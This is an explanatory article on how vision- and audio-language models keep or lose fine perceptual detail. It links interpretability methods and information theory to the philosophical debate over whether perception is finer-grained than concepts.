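# Fine-grained perceptual detail in AI systems' internal representations

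## From sensor to answer: where perceptual detail can be kept or lost

Many AI systems take in pictures or sound and answer in words, which are usually much coarser than the input. A model given a photograph of a greenish-blue wall may answer "blue", as it would for thousands of other walls. But the numbers it computes between the photograph and the answer may still distinguish this blue from similar shades. Research on fine-grained perceptual detail tries to find out how much of this detail survives inside the model, whether it affects the answer, and whether the model can report it when asked. Both engineers and philosophers of perception have contributed to this research, much of which relies on interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks.

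An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of its input. A *representation* is a pattern of activity inside a model that carries information about something, such as the colour of a patch. Content is *coarse* when it conveys only something's broad category, such as "blue" or "dog".

### The path of an image

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so it can answer questions about pictures. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides the usual design into a visual encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model that produces the text, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple example that connects an existing encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, to an existing language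 model, Vicuna, through a single matrix.

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. At the usual 8 bits, each number takes one of 256 values, so a pixel has about 16.8 million (256³) possible values. CLIP ViT-L/14 accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software first shrinks the photograph to that size. Shrinking a 12-megapixel phone picture leaves roughly one pixel for every 240 in the original, so much of the detail is lost before the neural network processes the image.

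The encoder then cuts the image into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, give the count for an image of height H and width W and a patch of side P:

N = HW / P² = (224 × 224) / (14 × 14) = 256.

Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector (a list of 1,024 numbers), then adds another vector that marks the patch's position. This step need not lose any detail. The whole image had 150,528 colour values and the 256 vectors hold 262,144 numbers in total, which is enough to keep every patch distinct.

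The vectors next pass through 24 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mix of the other vectors to each vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. By the end, the vector that began as one patch also carries information about its surroundings, and the design doesn't reserve any of its 1,024 numbers for the patch's colour. The network itself can begin to lose fine detail in these layers. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions, which seldom give an exact shade.

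The layer that designers read from also matters. Liu and colleagues tried the grid of vectors both before and after the encoder's last layer. According to Tiwari, Stoica and colleagues (2026) in *Feature Recovery for Object Understanding After Irreversible Fire Damage*, earlier points in the encoder keep more spatial detail, but later ones, especially after the join with the language model, produce vectors in the form that the language model was trained to process.

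That join is the *projector*, a small network that converts the encoder's activations into the format a language model accepts. In LLaVA it is one learned matrix, W, applied to each of the encoder's vectors Z:

H = W · Z.

The resulting vectors, H, are called visual tokens and have the same length as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA's projector takes in 256 vectors and outputs 256. Other designs reduce the number at this step to save computation, by widely varying amounts. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) lists 576 visual tokens per image for LLaVA-1.5 (a later version with a 336-pixel encoder), 256 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 32 for MiniGPT-4.

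How a model compresses an image matters as much as how many visual tokens it keeps. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896 by 896 image into 4,096 patches, then averages each block of 16 encoder vectors into one, leaving 256. Two blocks with the same average become indistinguishable after this step, even if their patches were very different. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL instead uses a small learned network to merge each 2 by 2 block into one visual token, so training can shape what the merger keeps. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also sends features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, so detail dropped by the encoder's last layer can still reach the language model. Many models shrink large images less at the start by cutting them into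 tiles, often 448 by 448 pixels, and encoding each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives 256 visual tokens per tile as typical.

According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which describes the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the vectors of any other tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model then runs the picture and question together through its layers. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) call the final step unembedding. The model turns its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses those to choose the next token. It then appends that token and runs again. If the token is "blue", the reader learns only that, even if the activation held other information.

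Training determines which of these parts can adapt to the questions people ask. Liu and colleagues kept LLaVA's encoder fixed and trained the projector first, then the projector and the language model together. The language model could therefore learn to use the encoder's vectors better, but the encoder would still lose any shade it had lost before. The Qwen Team trained only the merger at first, then all the parts together, including the encoder.

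Some models have no separate encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard design with these "encoder-free" models, which feed projected image patches straight into the language model and leave it to learn to process images by itself. These models have no projector after an encoder where one could look for lost detail, and the early layers of the language model have to do the visual processing that an encoder would otherwise do.

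### The path of a sound

An audio-language model, which is a language model joined to a sound encoder, follows much the same plan. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which software first samples the sound 16,000 times a second and converts it into a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder then shortens this sequence sixteenfold, so each vector it outputs covers about 160 milliseconds, roughly the length of a short syllable. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a smaller model, LFM2-Audio, whose encoder outputs vectors twice as often, one every 80 milliseconds. A projector then converts each vector's 512 numbers into the 2,048 that the language model needs.

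Some systems replace these vectors with codes from a fixed set. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that turns every 600 samples of sound, a fortieth of a second, into one of 4,096 codes and treats the codes like words. This is a harder limit than anything in LLaVA, because the language model cannot tell apart two slightly different stretches of sound that yield the same codes.

### Grain, and three different resolutions

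The *grain* of a representation, or of a given way of reading it, is the smallest difference in the input that it can distinguish. A representation has fine grain for colour if it separates two neighbouring blues, and coarse grain if it separates only blue from green. The same representation can have fine grain for one property and coarse grain for another. For example, 32 visual tokens might record a wall's colour precisely but the position of a crack in it only roughly.

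The sensor, the representation and the answer each have their own resolution. Suppose two blue patches have blue values of 200 and 201 and are otherwise identical. The image file distinguishes them, and their activations inside the network will probably differ too, if only in a late decimal place. But a difference in activations doesn't guarantee that the patches can be told apart reliably. That depends on how the activations are read, and one method may succeed where another fails. The definition of grain mentions the method of reading because any claim about the grain of a model's activations is partly a claim about that method.

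A model's answer can lose detail through its choice of words. English has eleven basic colour words: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) takes these categories from classic research on human colour naming as the starting point for its tests of models. Spread over 16.8 million pixel values, eleven words average about 1.5 million values each. "Light blue" is more specific than "blue", and a six-digit code of the kind web designers use identifies one pixel value exactly. A model that answers "blue" may be giving the sort of answer people usually give, so its answer does not necessarily show the limit of what its vocabulary could express or what its activations hold.

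If an early stage gives two inputs exactly the same activations, later stages cannot separate them, and any detail in the answer that would distinguish them is a guess. A coarse answer does not show where detail was lost, because the loss could have occurred at any stage, including the last.

### Present, used and reportable

Suppose someone photographs two navy socks side by side, the left one slightly faded, and asks a vision-language model whether they make a pair. The fading is *present* if a researcher can read it from the model's activations. It is *used* if changing its representation changes the answer, for example if erasing the difference between the socks inside the model turns a "no" into a "yes". It is *reportable* if the model can say, when asked, that the left sock is paler.

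Even within one conversation, a detail can be present in the model's activations but not used, or used for one answer when the model cannot report it in the next. The model might answer that the socks match because both are navy, even though a researcher could easily tell the two shades apart from its activations. Or the fading might lead the model to answer "no", but when the person asks what the difference is, the model replies that the ribbing doesn't match. Whether a detail is used also depends on the question. A difference in shade that has no effect on the answer to "What are these?" may determine the answer to "Do they match?"

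Even if nothing in its activations distinguishes the two socks, the model might also guess correctly that the left one has faded, because faded socks are common and the question suggests a mismatch. A detail counts as reportable only if what the model says depends on it.

An *introspective report* is a more demanding case than a statement about socks. It is a model's statement about its own internal state that depends causally on that state and not only on the visible text. Whereas "The left sock is paler" is a claim about the world, "My representation of the left sock differs from my representation of the right one" is a claim about the model. But the model could also produce the second sentence from general knowledge of how neural networks work.

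### Tools for reading and changing activations

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether a property can be read from them. To probe for shade, they record the activations for many images whose shade they know, then fit a set of weights so that a weighted sum of the numbers in each activation predicts the shade. OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* used the same method, fitting linear classifiers to CLIP's fixed features to test how well they served other tasks. Success on new images shows, at most, that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, and the model itself may never compute that sum. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out.

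The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's final word-scoring step to an earlier layer to see which words that layer's activation is closest to. Lincroft and colleagues warn that this is an approximation, because later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high halfway through, and information that the model relies on may never show up as a top-ranked word. The readout can also miss perceptual detail because it consists of vocabulary tokens. A shade between two colour words may leave little trace in it, even when the activation records that shade precisely.

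*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another to test whether the model uses the information they carry. In the sock example, a researcher would run the model on a photograph of a matching pair and save the activation at one layer and position. They would then run it on the photograph with the faded sock, replace the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from "no" towards "yes". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other.

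Patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. If the photographs differ in lighting as well as fading, the experiment cannot show which difference changed the answer. A clean positive result shows at most that this activation carries a difference that affects this answer, for inputs like these. A negative result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model sometimes has backup components that take over when a researcher disturbs the usual ones.

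A *concept vector* is a direction in activation space associated with a concept. Researchers usually find one by subtracting one average activation from another. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025), the researchers make a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. The vector captures whatever differed between the two prompts, so the researchers' label for it is an interpretation. If text in capitals also tends to be angry, for example, the vector will also partly represent anger.

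*Concept injection* adds such a vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its input. Researchers replace the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α sets the strength. They know what they added, and nothing in the prompt mentions it, so they can check the model's description of its own state against a known fact about that state. A correct description shows that the model's words depend on the injected state, but the model may not describe its ordinary states equally well, because an injected activation may be unlike any that a real input produces.

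Naming a concept does not automatically show that a model has recognized it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model whose neurons an experimenter stimulates so that it tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation pushes it towards that word. The researchers therefore prefer to ask, for example, whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes".

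## The philosophical argument that perception is finer than concepts

Since the early 1980s, philosophers have argued about whether people perceive detail that their concepts cannot capture. A similar problem arises when a model answers "blue" while its activations distinguish many blues, and the philosophers' arguments suggest ways to test for it.

Tye's *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain* defines a *concept* as a mental representation of a kind that can occur in thought. Someone with the concept red can think that this apple is red, that no lemon is red, and so on. The *content* of an experience is how it represents the world, and the experience is accurate if the world is that way. Conceptualists hold that this content consists entirely of concepts the perceiver has, and nonconceptualists deny this.

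### The argument from fineness of grain

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans asked whether we really understand the idea that people have a colour concept for every shade they can tell apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), the argument from fineness of grain goes back to this question. With red27 and red29 standing for two very similar shades, it runs roughly as follows:

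1. People can tell red27 from red29 by looking.
2. If people can tell two shades apart by looking, their experience represents the two shades differently.
3. Most people have no separate concepts for red27 and red29, and judge both simply to be red.
4. If concepts exhausted the content of experience, any two experiences that differed in content would involve different concepts.
5. Therefore, concepts do not exhaust the content of experience.

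Estimates of how many colours and pitches people can tell apart seem to support Evans. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, cites an estimate of about ten million discriminable colours, while English has eleven basic colour words. Hearing has a similar gap. *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision* estimates that people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but can tell many thousands apart.

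But Mandik objects that this comparison counts only common single words, while people can also combine concepts. Someone who has never heard of vermilion can still think of a shade as redder than orange and more orange than blood-red, and a few concepts can be combined in an unlimited number of ways. A nonconceptualist can't defend the premise that people lack concepts for individual shades by counting words, but would have to show that no combination of concepts is specific enough.

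Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, instead rejects the step from telling shades apart to experiencing each one differently. When two samples lie side by side, he suggests, the visual system may class both as orange and separately register that they differ, perhaps with the left one redder. Seeing orange23 next to orange24 could then be exactly like seeing orange27 next to orange28. Part of his evidence is that people do much worse when they see samples one after the other. Most can then reliably match only a few dozen colours, even in ideal conditions. If people have only about a hundred colour responses to single surfaces, Papineau's illustrative figure, about a hundred concepts would cover them. The usual explanation for the poor matching is that people see more shades than they can remember, and the matching scores alone cannot rule that out.

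Tye also distinguishes fineness of grain from *richness*. An experience is rich if it contains more information than the person can take up in judgement or belief. His main evidence for richness is a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds. People who tried to report all twelve letters managed four at most. But when a tone signalled which row to report, just after the letters had vanished, they typically got at least three of its four letters right. Since they could not know in advance which row they would need, information about all three rows must have outlasted the display. The result shows that people lose detail before they can report it, but the lost detail need not have been too fine for their concepts, since they have a concept for every letter of the alphabet.

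### "That shade" and the problem of memory

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell replied that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as red or scarlet. Someone looking at a sample can also think of its colour as "that shade", a *demonstrative concept*, which picks out something by pointing to it and so can be as specific as the thing itself. McDowell agrees that detail is lost between seeing a colour and believing that something is red, but he explains the loss as a move from a specific concept ("coloured thus") to a less specific one ("red").

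McDowell also had a reason unrelated to colour for thinking that perception is conceptual. He and Bill Brewer, another conceptualist, argue that an experience can justify a belief only if its content is conceptual. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, points out that this commits them to the claim that perceptual content *must* be conceptual. Describing a possible person who sees a difference without having concepts for the things that differ would therefore refute them.

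Kelly finds such a person by using a requirement that McDowell imposes. McDowell says that the ability to think of "that shade" counts as a concept only if it outlasts the sample, even if only briefly. Kelly calls his version of this the *re-identification condition*. To have a demonstrative concept of something, a person must be able to recognise it reliably as the same thing after an interval, which may be extremely short. The person can make occasional mistakes but can't be answering at random.

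To motivate the condition, Kelly imagines someone who consistently says that a triangle and a square are different shapes. An examiner then shows the triangle ten times and asks each time whether it is the shape that was on the left before. The person says "yes" five times and "no" five times. Kelly concludes that this person does not know what "that shape" is, even though they can distinguish it from the square. He then replaces the shapes with two similar greens. It seems quite possible that someone could always tell the greens apart side by side, yet answer at random when shown only one of them.

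Diana Raffman had already argued in 1995 that ordinary perceivers are in this position. People can distinguish some similar shades side by side but not across a delay. As Mandik sets out the argument, two blues produce different experiences even when a person sees them at different times. If the person had a concept of the first blue, they would remember it at least until the second appeared. They do not remember it, so they experienced a blue for which they had no concept. Unlike Kelly's argument, this one depends on how human memory actually works. Mandik accepts that people tend to remember for a few seconds whatever they have conceptualised, but denies that the blues must look different when people see them separately. A patch may look merely light blue on its own, and look darker than its neighbour only when the neighbour is there.

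In *Demonstrative Concepts Without Re-Identification*, Chuard (2006) rejects Kelly's condition, arguing that it is less intuitive than it seems, poorly motivated, and dependent on a confusion between different kinds of concepts. One of his examples is a woman who has lost all memory of her own life but keeps her general knowledge. She can identify a triangle as a triangle, but can't recognise it as the shape she saw a moment ago. Kelly's condition applies only when nothing interferes with memory, which weakens the example. But Kelly also concedes that he sees no obvious reason why someone looking at a colour can't think "that colour is darker than a McIntosh apple" without being able to recognise the colour later. If that is enough for a demonstrative concept, poor memory for shades is not an objection to McDowell's view.

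Other objections are that the appeal to demonstrative concepts is circular. Heck argues that a person can point to a shade in thought only because they already see it, so the pointing cannot be what gives the experience its content. Tye supports this with cases of misperception. Suppose a wall looks a shade that it isn't, and no sample of the apparent shade is present. The concept "that shade" would have to refer to the shade the wall appears to have, but the concept was supposed to explain that appearance. Brewer replies that seeing the sample is the same thing as having a thought-like content that includes "that shade", so neither comes first. This reply avoids the circle, but someone who doubts conceptualism has little reason to accept it. Even a complete defence of demonstrative concepts would only block Evans's argument. Conceptualists would still have to show that people could not have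 the experience without the concepts.

### How perception might carry its detail

In 1981, Fred Dretske described the gap differently. A signal carries the information that something is blue in *digital* form if it carries no more specific information about that thing, and in *analog* form if it also carries something more specific, such as the exact shade. In this sense, even a digital photograph of a blue wall carries the fact that the wall is blue in analog form, while the word "blue" carries it in digital form. One signal can carry different facts in different forms. A six-digit colour code carries "blue" in analog form, because it also gives the shade, but it carries the exact colour value in digital form.

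Dretske thought that the senses deliver information in analog form and that concepts belong to a later stage, which extracts the facts a person needs and discards the rest. A vision-language model makes a similar conversion when it turns an activation into the word "blue". Dretske's distinction requires only that the activation carry more information about the colour than the word does, so the activation need not vary continuously. Ji and colleagues have since used information theory to analyse the loss in this kind of conversion, in their work on why experience is hard to put into words.

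Christopher Peacocke proposed an account of perceptual content that is not made up of concepts. In his account, an experience's *scenario content* is a way of filling the space around the perceiver. To specify it, the theorist sets up an origin and directions fixed to the perceiver's body, then states what surface, if any, lies at each point and what colour and texture it has. The experience is accurate if the real surroundings fit this description. The theorist may need centimetres and degrees to write the description, but the perceiver need not have either concept. For example, someone can see that a door is exactly *that* far away without seeing the distance in any unit.

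Peacocke also argues that perceptual content depends partly on how a person perceives a property. The same figure can look like a square or like a diamond, although its shape does not change. The phrase "that shape" refers to the same shape both times, so it does not capture the difference. Tye replies that individual figures look one way or another, but shapes as such do not. If Peacocke is right, a full description of perceptual content needs more than a list of the properties a person sees.

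Heck's distinction between states and contents limits what fineness of grain can prove. A *state* is nonconceptual if someone can be in it without having the concepts needed to describe its content. A *content* is nonconceptual if it is a different kind of thing from the content of a belief. A novice might see a chip as red27 while a colour expert believes that the chip is red27. The novice doesn't need the expert's concept to be in that state, but both states might still represent the same fact. Someone can accept or reject nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents separately, so an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out four positions.

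Evans's premises are about which concepts a perceiver needs, so on their own they support only the claim about states. José Luis Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio doubt that either claim can be true without the other. Bermúdez asks why beliefs should require concepts and perceptions should not, if both have the same kind of content. Toribio argues that a description of content must be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, which depends on its abilities. Both arguments are plausible, but they add premises that the colour data do not establish.

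### Specific shades and general categories

If people always see specific shades, we need to explain how they recognise at a glance that scarlet and burgundy are both red. In *Perceptual Abstraction*, Westfall and Green distinguish two possibilities. In *explicit abstraction*, perception produces a separate label that represents red and nothing more specific. In *implicit abstraction*, perception organises its representations of specific shades so that a later process can sort them easily, but it produces no separate label.

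Perception might do this by pulling each shade slightly towards the nearest typical red or purple, so that two reds look more alike than they are, and a red and a purple on either side of the boundary look more different. Or it might leave the shades alone and change only how it encodes them. Westfall and Green imagine a system that writes each shade as a string of ones and zeros, with a mirror-symmetric string for every red (110011 or 101101) and a repeating one for every purple (101010). No string stands for red in general, but a later process could find the reds by checking for symmetry.

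The brain seems to recode objects in a comparable way. At early stages of vision, different kinds of object produce patterns of neural activity so entangled that only a complicated rule could separate them. At a later stage, in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a weighted sum of the activity can separate them. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, in this case of a model's activations. If the probe can detect "red", the model may have a label for red, or it may only represent shades in a way that would make a label easy to produce.

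Better discrimination across a category boundary does not establish a label either, because distorted shades would produce the same result. Westfall and Green therefore propose a stricter *Dissimilarity Test*. Suppose a purplish red looks more like a reddish purple than like an orangey red. If some perceptual process treats the two reds alike and the purple differently, similarity cannot explain its behaviour, and a label probably does. Westfall and Green know of no persuasive evidence that human colour perception passes this test, but they argue that shape perception does. In one experiment, a figure disappeared and two others appeared, one on each side of where it had been. People tended to see a solid disc move and turn into a solid square rather than a ring, although the ring looks more like the disc. In over 80% of cases, they saw motion towards the figure that matched the original in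 having or lacking a hole.

Westfall and Green defend a compromise on which these labels are concepts, but the representations of specific shades need not be. Evans's argument is compatible with this position, because it counts only against the view that *all* perceptual content is conceptual.

### What carries over to a machine

Of the argument's premises, the one about discrimination carries over best to AI systems. Researchers can avoid Papineau's objection by giving a model one shade at a time and comparing the activations it produces. A difference between those activations cannot come from comparing neighbouring patches, because each input contains only one. Researchers still have to show that the difference is large enough to be reliable.

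The step from discrimination to experience does not carry over to AI systems. Theories of human vision include early states with content that ordinary perceivers have no concepts for. One example is the zero-crossing, a mathematical marker of a sharp change in brightness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such states count as nonconceptual because they operate independently of the person's beliefs. An image encoder's activations are more like these early states than like the experiences that McDowell and Kelly disagree about. Showing that the activations are nonconceptual in this sense is fairly easy, but it does not help settle the dispute about experience.

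It is also unclear what counts as a model having a concept, so a test has to use something observable, such as the descriptions the model gives. Mandik's point about combinations applies even more strongly to models, since they can write colour codes as well as phrases. A test should therefore compare the detail in a model's internal representations with the most specific description the model can reliably give.

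People and vision-language models differ most in memory. A person who looks away from a paint chip has only a memory of it. When a model receives two pictures in one conversation, the vectors from the first usually stay in its context, where the language model can still attend to them while it processes the second. An apparent memory task may therefore be closer to a side-by-side comparison for the model.

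### Three tests

With these changes, the debate yields three tests for an AI system. They concern the content of its states and what it can do with that content, but passing all three would not settle whether it is conscious. Evans seems to have thought that perceptual information is unconscious until it becomes input to a system that thinks and applies concepts.

To test whether a model discriminates more finely than its vocabulary does, researchers can look for pairs of patches that it describes identically, even when asked for its most specific description, and check whether it can tell them apart. If a probe separates the activations for the two patches, the difference is present in the activations. If the model's answers also reliably distinguish the patches, it uses some difference between them. Researchers need activations from patches shown singly to determine whether the model represents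 each shade or only registers a contrast when both are in view.

A model can write "that shade" whatever its activations contain, so the phrase is not evidence that the model can single out a present state by pointing to it. The test needs a question that can be answered correctly only by picking out the right target. To test pointing to something in a picture, a researcher could mark one of several nearly identical blue patches and ask which of the others matches it. To test pointing to an internal state, the researcher could change the activation at one position and ask the model where the change occurred, as some concept-injection experiments do. Heck's objection that pointing can pick out a detail only if the system already represents it applies in both cases.

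To test whether the model can recognise that state again later, researchers can adapt Kelly's experiment with the two greens. The model sees both patches, then one alone, and has to say whether that patch was the one on the left. If it answers at chance over many trials, it fails, however well it distinguished the greens at first. To make this a test of memory, researchers also have to remove the first picture from the context and decide what to leave in its place. If they leave only the model's note that both patches were "green", nothing in its input can help it choose, and it will do no better than chance. If the note contains two precise colour codes, the model might pass by using the codes, as a person might by writing down the numbers on the paint chips. A stricter version would save an activation from the first viewing, put it back into the model later without the picture, and ask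 whether the new patch matches.

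## What information theory and the mathematics of training predict

Tests like these can show that a model loses detail between its activations and its answer. Information theory provides a way to measure the loss, and theories of how networks learn categories predict which details will degrade most.

### Counting lost detail in bits

The *entropy* of a variable X, written H(X), measures how uncertain its value is. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the value, and its unit is the bit:

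H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each value x. Suppose a patch can have any of 1,024 shades, all equally likely. Each question can rule out half of the remaining shades, so ten questions are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and the entropy is 10 bits. If some shades were more common than others, the patch would be easier to guess and the entropy would be lower.

Now suppose a model describes the patch with one of eight colour names, Y, each covering 128 shades. It takes three questions to find out which name the model used, so the name carries 3 bits. Someone who hears the name still has 128 shades to choose from, which takes another seven questions. This remaining uncertainty is the *conditional entropy*, H(X|Y). The *mutual information*, I(X;Y), is the amount by which the name reduces the uncertainty:

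I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 10 − 7 = 3 bits.

The answer has lost the other 7 bits.

This calculation assumes that the model always gives the same shade the same name. Suppose instead that it chooses at random between two names for each shade, but still uses all eight names equally often overall. The name's entropy is still 3 bits, but 1 of them comes from the random choice, so the name carries only 2 bits about the shade and the loss rises to 8 bits. A model that uses many colour words is therefore not necessarily precise about colour.

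According to the *data-processing inequality*, no later stage can hold more information about the input than an earlier one, provided that each stage learns about the input only through the stage before it. For a shade X, an encoder's activations A, a language model's activations B and an answer Y:

H(X) ≥ I(X;A) ≥ I(X;B) ≥ I(X;Y).

Researchers can therefore use a model's answers to work out the least information its earlier stages must have held. If a model reliably sorts patches into 32 equally common shades, its answers carry 5 bits about the shade, so every earlier stage must have held at least 5 bits. If it only answers "blue", the minimum is much lower. The answers alone can't establish a maximum in either case.

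A "stage" here has to include everything the model passes on. The last layer of Qwen3-VL's encoder is not a stage by itself, because some features bypass it. A single position in the text is not a stage either. The vector for the last word of a question contains nothing about the picture when it enters the language model, but attention then copies information into it from the visual tokens. A researcher who probes only that position may therefore find more detail in later layers, although the model as a whole has gained none.

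### Richness and ineffability

*Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) uses these quantities to explain why human experience seems too detailed to put into words. A state, such as seeing red, is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The paper identifies the *richness* of such a state, S, with its entropy, H(S), and its *ineffability* with the information that a verbal message M leaves out, H(S|M). If the 1,024 shades were experiences and the eight names were the only possible messages, the richness would be 10 bits and the ineffability 7 bits.

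In this model, much of the information in an experience is lost before a person speaks. Working memory activity follows a path through a space of possible brain states and settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called *attractors*. Many paths end in the same attractor, so knowing the attractor is not enough to work out the path. Speech draws only on the attractor, so by the data-processing inequality a message cannot carry more information about the experience than the attractor does. Language then discards more detail. For example, someone who says they "saw a fat cat" leaves out its colour, size and pose.

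The model also explains how people can know that they have lost detail they cannot describe. An attractor might include an estimate of how many states lead to it, which measures the information lost. Ji and colleagues apply this to Sperling's experiment with the briefly flashed letters. Working memory might hold the letters of the cued row, a summary of the whole display and an estimate of what the summary omits. People could then truthfully report having seen more letters than they can name. In principle, an AI system could also report that it had lost detail that it could not recover.

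Another of their distinctions applies more directly to AI systems. A process has *direct access* to a state if it takes that state as its input, and *informational access* if its input only shares some information with the state. The final step of a language model, which scores possible next words, has direct access only to the last layer's activation but informational access to anything from earlier layers that this activation still reflects.

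Entropy depends on how likely each state is, and nobody knows the probabilities of all possible brain states. Ji and colleagues therefore also use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given state. This measure also avoids treating thoughts as similar just because they occur together. If Bob happened to think of Beethoven whenever Alice thought of tennis, his thoughts would carry a lot of information about hers in Shannon's sense, although the two have nothing in common. Ji and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to prove an upper limit on how much of Alice's experience her message fails to convey to Bob. The limit rises with the difference between their brains.

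The account shows that experience could be purely physical and still be hard to describe. But information loss cannot be a sign of consciousness, because any program that converts photographs into colour names loses information in the same way. It is also uncertain how much information people lose when they describe an experience. Ji and colleagues point out that a message of n characters, from an alphabet of 256, carries at most 8n bits, whereas the brain has up to about 100 billion neurons. But the number of neurons does not measure how much information an experience contains.

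### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information has a serious weakness as a measure of grain. Ji and colleagues note that a process loses no information if each of its outputs corresponds to only one input. A network that gives every picture different activations therefore loses no information, however small the differences are.

A network could represent blue by the number 3 and add a millionth for each step in shade, so that shade 417 becomes 3.000417. This number identifies the shade exactly, but if it is rounded to two decimal places, only the color blue can be recovered. Many models use the number format bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so they would store all these blues as 3. Random noise in the activations would have a similar effect.

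Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring *usable information*, which is the information that a limited reader can extract. A reader here is any procedure that takes in activations and assigns a probability to each possible shade. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct shade. The researcher chooses a family of readers, such as all linear probes, and compares two average penalties:

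usable information = (lowest penalty without the activations) − (lowest penalty with them).

For the 1,024 shades, the best reader without the activations has a penalty of 10 bits. Suppose a linear probe can use the activations to narrow the choice to 16 equally likely shades. Its penalty is then 4 bits, so the usable information is 6 bits. If the model's answer contains only 3 of those 6 bits, the probe can recover 3 bits that the answer leaves out. The activations may also contain the 4 bits that the probe missed.

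Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one stage to the next. An encrypted photograph contains all the information in the original, but a linear probe can extract almost none of it until someone decrypts the file. Later layers of a network can similarly make a property easier to extract. A probe that does better on layer 20 than on layer 10 doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which assumes no limit on how information is extracted.

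The best method for decoding detail from a representation depends on the question. A large network trained to reconstruct pixels from each layer may recover detail that a linear probe misses, but it may also fill gaps with what pictures usually contain. Finding out whether the model uses a detail requires testing how that detail affects the rest of the model.

### Why categories stretch some differences and shrink others

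People often find it easier to tell two stimuli apart when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary than on the same side, even if the physical difference is equal. Psychologists call this *categorical perception*. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, argue that efficient training on categories should produce the same effect in artificial networks.

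Cross-entropy, the standard training penalty for classifiers, is high when a network gives the correct category a low probability. On average, the part of this penalty that training can reduce is the sum of two terms. The first is the information about the category that the network loses between the input and its last hidden layer. The second measures how badly the output layer converts that layer's activations into probabilities. Minimizing the first term requires maximizing the mutual information between the activations and the category.

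Suppose that the only relevant feature is a hue, x, running from blue to green. Let Y be the category and A the slightly noisy activations of a layer with many units. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that, approximately,

I(Y;A) = I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx.

The first term on the right is the information that the hue itself carries about the category. The second is the amount that the network loses because its activations identify the hue imprecisely. F_cat(x) measures how sharply the category probabilities change at hue x:

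F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x),

where the sum runs over the categories and P′ is the rate at which a category's probability changes with hue. F_code(x) measures how precisely the activations identify the hue. No unbiased estimate of x from the activations can have a variance smaller than 1/F_code(x).

The ratio in the formula determines where precision matters most. Suppose that p, the probability that a hue counts as green, rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic (S-shaped) curve. F_cat is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary, where p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 where p is 0.99. An error of a given size in representing the hue therefore removes about 25 times as much category information at the boundary as it does where p is 0.99.

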